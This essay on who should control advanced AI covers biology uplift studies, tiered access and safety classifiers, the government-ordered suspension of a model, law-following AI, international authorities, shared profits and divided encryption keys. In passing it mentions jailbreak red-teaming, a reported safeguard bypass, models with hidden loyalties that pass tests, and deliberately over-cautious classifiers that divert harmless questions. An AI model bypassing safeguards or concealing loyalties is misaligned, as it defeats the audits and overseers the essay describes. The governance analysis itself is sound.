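On written tests, AI already replaces much of an expert's knowledge. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) asked expert virologists difficult questions about practical problems in their own specialities. The experts answered 22% correctly with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model answered 44% correctly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity-related problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

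Laboratory work gives a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. About half could use AI models as well as the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so few that the trial could hardly have detected a difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

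Together, these studies suggest that in 2025 AI was much better at telling beginners what to do than at making them able to do it. This is somewhat reassuring, because an attack requires the practical work. But the laboratory trial used models that are now well over a year old, and those available in December 2026 are far more capable. The trial also tested novices over only a few weeks. A trained biologist who lacked one piece of knowledge might gain more from AI, and so might a determined group with several years to practise.

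Wide access also does less for defence in biology than in computing. Every hospital needs good tools to protect its own computers, but a fairly small number of laboratories, health agencies and manufacturers develop vaccines and watch for new diseases. A government could give these organisations the strongest biological models without giving them to a hundred million other people. The political reasons for distributing AI do not require wide access to those models either, since a journalist can investigate a ministry with a model that refuses to help with dangerous pathogens.

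Barak considers such refusals a way to "buy time", because he expects open models to make the same information available eventually. He would use the time to build early-warning systems for new viruses, faster vaccine production and better protective equipment, and to screen synthetic DNA orders for signs of a weapon. Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than let people buy their own machines. These measures would help against natural pandemics or careless laboratories even if no terrorist ever used AI. But they would take years to put in place, and open models are only months behind closed ones.

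## Proposals for governing who gets access

One proposal is tiered access, in which users get different capabilities according to who they are and what they need. For example, the strongest biological models could be given to vaccine laboratories but not to the public. Companies already use tiered access. Other proposals would put new duties on developers, give control to an international body, or leave control where it is and share the gains.

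| Proposal | Who decides | How anyone checks | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered access | The developer, sometimes with its government | Vetting and monitoring of users | Terrorism and crime | Power of the developer and its chosen users |
| Compulsory sale of internal models | Lawmakers | Inspection of the company's computing | Secret use by insiders | Misuse, and a closer race |
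| Models that obey the law | Lawmakers and courts | Audits of training | Coups by executives or officials | Harm from bad laws |
| Sharing models among public bodies | Lawmakers | The bodies watch one another | Exclusive access for one leader | Leaks and collusion |
| An international authority or project | Member governments | Inspections | Races between countries | One worldwide holder |
| Shared income or computing power | Governments or developers | Public accounts | Poverty | Dependence on whoever pays |

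### Tiered access

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a very small group of organisations that defend computer systems or supply critical software. In June it released Fable 5 to the public and gave the Glasswing members Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. If a request seems to involve hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model answers it and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It made the classifiers deliberately cautious, so they also catch harmless questions. At launch, they diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

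Anthropic vets Mythos users. It now has one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. As of June, it planned to lift only the safeguards that interfered with an applicant's work, so a biologist would get help with viruses but not with hacking.

Anthropic also checks what people do once they have access. It keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests, and it logs every time a person looks at the data. Before the launch, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to give many kinds of forbidden help. They found none in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

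The formula for the risk from many users suggests that the public tier matters most. In the example with a hundred million users and a 63% yearly risk of catastrophe, safeguards that made each person a hundred times less dangerous would cut the risk to 1%. Giving 10,000 people the unrestricted model would add about 0.01 percentage points, even if they were no more trustworthy than the public. Vetting can therefore be imperfect as long as the group stays small and nobody steals its access.

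However, vetting also determines who gets protection. A hospital that Anthropic leaves out has to wait for a weaker tool while attackers look for other ways in. The forum user callumzc argued that Glasswing had exposed a gap in governance, and asked what criteria Anthropic should use if it decides who gets powerful models first. One suggestion was to distribute access in ways that defend democratic governments. That might be a good rule, but a private company would then decide which governments count as democratic.

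Price creates further tiers of access. *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (Barlow, 2026) reports that early users called the launch a "preview of AI inequality". *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026) reports that by 20 July the more expensive plans included Fable 5 with reduced usage limits, while people on cheaper plans had to pay for it with credits.

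The American government soon showed that it could overrule Anthropic's tiers. On 12 June, three days after the launch, it ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

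*Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Fable was back by 2 July, with new guardrails and limited access. The episode is reassuring for anyone who fears that a company could defy its government, since Anthropic complied the same day, but less so for people outside the United States. In *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe wrote that the decision had caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers elsewhere, who urged their own governments to act. A hospital in Manchester or Nairobi that relied on the model to defend its network would have lost access to it overnight because of a letter its own government had no say in.

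### Making companies sell what they use

Tiered access leaves the developer's own leaders in the top tier. Cotra is interested in requiring AI companies to let anyone buy access to any model the companies use internally. Executives could then not use a model that is better at strategy or hacking than the ones available to their customers, and the public would learn what the best models can do. OpenAI would probably have had to sell access to the unreleased model that wrote its 722 mathematical manuscripts.

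Cotra adds that a third party would have to verify compliance. An inspector could compare the work done in a company's data centres with the list of models it sells, and ask about any work unrelated to those models. But a company could obey the rule and still keep most of the benefit. It might run a million copies of its best model for its own research and sell access to only a thousand, or charge a price that hardly anyone could pay. To prevent this, lawmakers would also have to regulate prices and limit the share of computing power a company may reserve for itself.

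Developers need time with a model before they can tell whether it is safe to sell. If the law gave them 30 days for testing, their head start would be modest at today's pace of research. But if AI made research ten times as fast, they could make about ten months of today's progress in those 30 days.

The biggest drawback is that terrorists could buy the models too. A company could sell a version with safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, but insiders with the unrestricted version would then keep the advantage the rule is meant to remove. One compromise would be to offer the unrestricted version only to rival companies, public bodies and auditors on a list the developer does not control.

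Rivals could train their own models on what they bought, which would make it harder for one company to pull ahead. This would reduce the danger of a monopoly but might make losing control of AI more likely, because a tighter race leaves less time for alignment. Cotra raises this concern about efforts to keep several companies level.

Stix and colleagues instead propose regulating who uses a model inside the company that develops it. Employees would get access according to what their work requires, perhaps with security clearances. One team would supervise daily internal use, and a separate board would oversee decisions about it. Before using a new model internally, the company would give cleared staff and the relevant government agencies a report on the model's capabilities and safety tests. Governments might offer companies energy supplies and better security in return for this openness.

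Some regulators may not need new powers to demand such reports. Stix and colleagues found that in most of the more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU legal texts they examined, the word "deploy" could cover a company's internal use of a model. But they address their recommendations to the companies. An oversight board protects well against a careless employee but poorly against a chief executive who can dismiss its members.

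### Models that obey the law

Cotra's other proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law and not the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do something different. Such a model would refuse an executive's order to plan a coup. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, told the Future of Life Institute podcast that AI systems could also follow company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people or institutions. He would like such systems in place before progress becomes very fast, because people may then have to hand over a lot of work to AI in a hurry.

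The reports would need a low rate of false alarms and carefully chosen recipients. If a company's AI did ten million tasks a day and wrongly reported one in every 1,000, investigators would get 10,000 false reports a day and would soon stop reading them. At a rate of one in a million, they would get ten. Sending the reports to several institutions protects against a recipient who is part of the plot, but it also lets each institution see private business.

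Barak's objection to an AI that leaks secrets on its own judgement is weaker here, since lawmakers could decide in advance what the AI must report and to whom, much as a bank's alarm is set up in advance. Lawmakers would still have to settle what the AI should do when a president and a court disagree.

Law-following also protects people only as well as the law does. In March 1933, amid arrests and intimidation, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act gave the dictatorship a legal form, and many officials obeyed for that reason. An AI that followed every valid statute might have obeyed too. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by telling developers to train models to put constitutional limits above later decrees and to refuse some acts, such as firing on a legislature, even if the law required them. But someone would have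 to decide which acts models must refuse, and an autocratic government would choose different ones.

Auditors would have to examine a model's training data and training code to check that it obeys the law, because a model with a secret loyalty could still give good answers in tests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend such audits in *AI-Enabled Coups*, along with security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from tampering with a model.

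They also propose that officials not use government AI for partisan purposes, that armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that no one person command enough military AI to carry out a coup. The last rule is easier to check than a rule about loyalty, since a legislature can count how many machines each commander controls. But it would offer little protection if all the commanders relied on the same AI adviser, or if their machines shared a flaw that someone else could exploit.

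Davidson and colleagues also propose that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies, such as the legislature, the courts and outside auditors. A few dozen institutions would pose far less risk of terrorism than a billion users. The institutions would need their own computing power and technical staff, and a way to confirm that the developer had not given them a weaker model. Several bodies would offer little more protection than one if the president could appoint and dismiss the heads of all of them.

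### International control

National rules do not bind foreign developers, and a government can exempt itself from its own rules. In a May 2023 post, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how they are deployed. Smaller companies and open-source projects working below the threshold would be exempt. They also suggested that governments might combine the leading efforts into one project, or agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

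Governments did not create the authority. They held summits and founded national institutes to test models, but Britain's institute, the best known, has no power to stop a release. Altman changed his position, telling the US Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and install cameras, and their reports give other countries early warning. But they could not prevent North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006. A trained AI model would be easier to hide than uranium, because a person can copy its parameters onto ordinary storage drives and carry them away.

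The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted public institutions to build AI as well as inspect it. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he argued for a multilateral network of research laboratories that would work on safe AI and on defensive AI that could protect people from dangerous systems. A network is better than a single laboratory in that researchers in one country could detect or resist a dangerous system from another, but it also creates more places from which someone could steal a model.

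Governments have not built this network either. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit lab that works on safer kinds of AI. It can pursue the research he had in mind, but a single non-profit cannot give countries joint control over the strongest systems.

Later proposals describe forms of joint control that the United States might accept. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) draws on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with 61% of the votes but needed some other members' support for important decisions. The founders started work under interim agreements and settled the permanent ones years later. This order would suit AI, since superintelligence could arrive before a full treaty is negotiated.

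An American majority would make the project more attractive to the United States and less attractive to China. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 founded a rival organisation with its allies. Two satellite networks could coexist without much danger, but two superintelligence projects would race each other. A project limited to democracies could still stop its members from racing one another, and it would give Britain or Japan a say that they lacked when Washington cut off Fable.

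The host country would have the most power in any joint project. If all the data centres were in Texas, the American government could seize them whatever the voting rules were. Members could spread the data centres across several countries, but that would make the project slower and harder to protect from spies.

### The Manchester Compact

The newest international proposal asks for much less. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

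- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's help in evaluating companies' models. He also said that elected governments should shape AI's future. His priorities changed quickly. When Burnham was about to become prime minister, Manthorpe reported that Burnham and his team did not regard AI as a priority in itself. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he was already presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement.

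The third guardrail would be an improvement if it gave inspectors a right to enter laboratories, since METR needed Anthropic's permission to investigate there. But according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute itself said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Inspectors may therefore be able to confirm that a company did its tests, but not that the model is safe.

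The compact is weaker on who should hold superintelligence. An AI that did exactly what a dictator wanted would satisfy the first guardrail, unless the final text specifies whose wishes count and who may intervene. The inspectors would check developers but not the governments that use their systems. "Bad actors" presumably means criminals and terrorists, but the most dangerous user of a superintelligence could be one of the leaders at the summit. Governments could close these gaps by accepting inspections of their own military and intelligence projects, but they are unlikely to do so voluntarily.

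*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the British think tank Chatham House, says that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. But those two governments have the least reason to accept limits, since each hopes to lead. An agreement without them could still set common standards for the countries that buy American and Chinese models, and a large enough group of customers might persuade companies to meet them.

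### Sharing the gains

If nobody can agree on who should control superintelligence, governments or companies could still promise everyone a share of what it produces. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021) proposed an annual tax on large companies of 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares, and a 2.5% tax on privately held land. The taxes would go into a fund, and every American adult would receive part of it. In 2024, Altman suggested instead giving people a share of an advanced model's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to donate much of their profit if it became enormous by historical standards.

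Such promises cost companies little today because the profits are hypothetical. They could also make a race less reckless by giving rivals less reason to fear coming second. Suppose a company pays out a fifth of any profit above 1% of world output, which is now very roughly $120 trillion a year. If its profit reaches 2% of world output, the payment comes to about $29 a year for each person on Earth. If its profit reaches half of world output, the payment rises to about $1,430 each. That would change the lives of the poorest people, but a company that earned half of the world's income might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

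Alaska shows that a guaranteed share can be insecure even under an ordinary democratic government. Since 1982 the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, which reduced each resident's payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full sum. Alaskans could at least campaign for a bigger dividend and vote for candidates who promised one, but people who depended on the owner of an obedient superintelligence might have no way to object.

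In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised anything beyond that to the non-profit that controlled the company. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26% instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but it would be worth less than the original promise if the company became as rich as a superintelligence could make it.

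A share of computing power gives people more independence than cash, because they can use AI for their own purposes. But they still don't control that share if somebody else runs the machines. Anthropic's customers, for example, had paid for Fable and lost access within hours of the government's order. And if one company kept half of the world's computing power, it could match everyone else combined without a better model, however equally governments divided the other half.

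Shares in a company do not always carry votes. Anyone who buys Anthropic's publicly traded stock will have a claim on its profits but almost no influence over its decisions. To give people control, a scheme has to give them something they can withhold, such as a vote that can remove the directors or ownership of data centres the developer cannot do without.

### Restraining whoever governs

An organisation able to stop every unauthorised superintelligence would itself be dangerous. If it also had a superintelligence, its leaders could abuse it in the ways people fear a chief executive or president would, with no foreign rival left to oppose them. Even the gradual handover that Dickens describes would need something like a remote kill switch on all data centres, and anyone with sole control of that switch could shut down all AI except their own.

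One safeguard is to make several parties approve each important use. The members of a joint project could encrypt its model and divide the key, so that nobody could run the model without enough of the pieces. Suppose there are nine key holders. Each has a 20% chance of being willing to join a plot, and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate request or being out of reach. If they act independently, the number of approvals required has these effects:

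| Approvals required | Chance that plotters have enough | Chance that a legitimate use fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (a single holder) | 20% | 10% |
| 5 of 9 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 9 of 9 | under 0.0001% | 61% |

A simple majority of nine members is better than a single holder at both preventing plots and allowing legitimate uses. Requiring all nine to agree makes a plot almost impossible but also prevents most legitimate uses. A project might therefore require five approvals for routine research and seven for anything that could be used to overpower a country, so that any three members could block a dangerous plan.

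The figures assume that the key holders act independently. If all nine took orders from one president, the chance of a successful plot would be 20% under every rule. Choosing holders from different countries, political parties and professions would help, but a powerful state could still bribe or threaten several of them. A divided key also gives no protection if an engineer has kept an unencrypted copy of the model, or if the model has a hidden loyalty and acts on it as soon as the holders switch it on.

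The parties could also make AI easier to stop than to use. For example, any two of the nine might be able to suspend a project for a month, while seven would have to agree before it could resume a dangerous activity. A plotter who gained control of two members could then cause expensive delays but not command the system. During a war, however, an enemy might use the suspension to disable a country's defences, so armed forces would press for an exemption that would let them keep using AI while everybody else had to stop.

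Separating powers would limit the damage further. One institution could write the rules, another could inspect the data centres and a third could run the model, each with its own staff and its own AI from a different developer. Law-following models could report abuses to all three. Interim agreements that expire after a few years would force leaders to ask for their powers again, as long as members were still strong enough to refuse. To preserve that strength, the project could cap the ability of its own AI so that the members' older systems could together defeat it. Dickens's plan relies on the same condition, which is harder to meet the faster AI improves.
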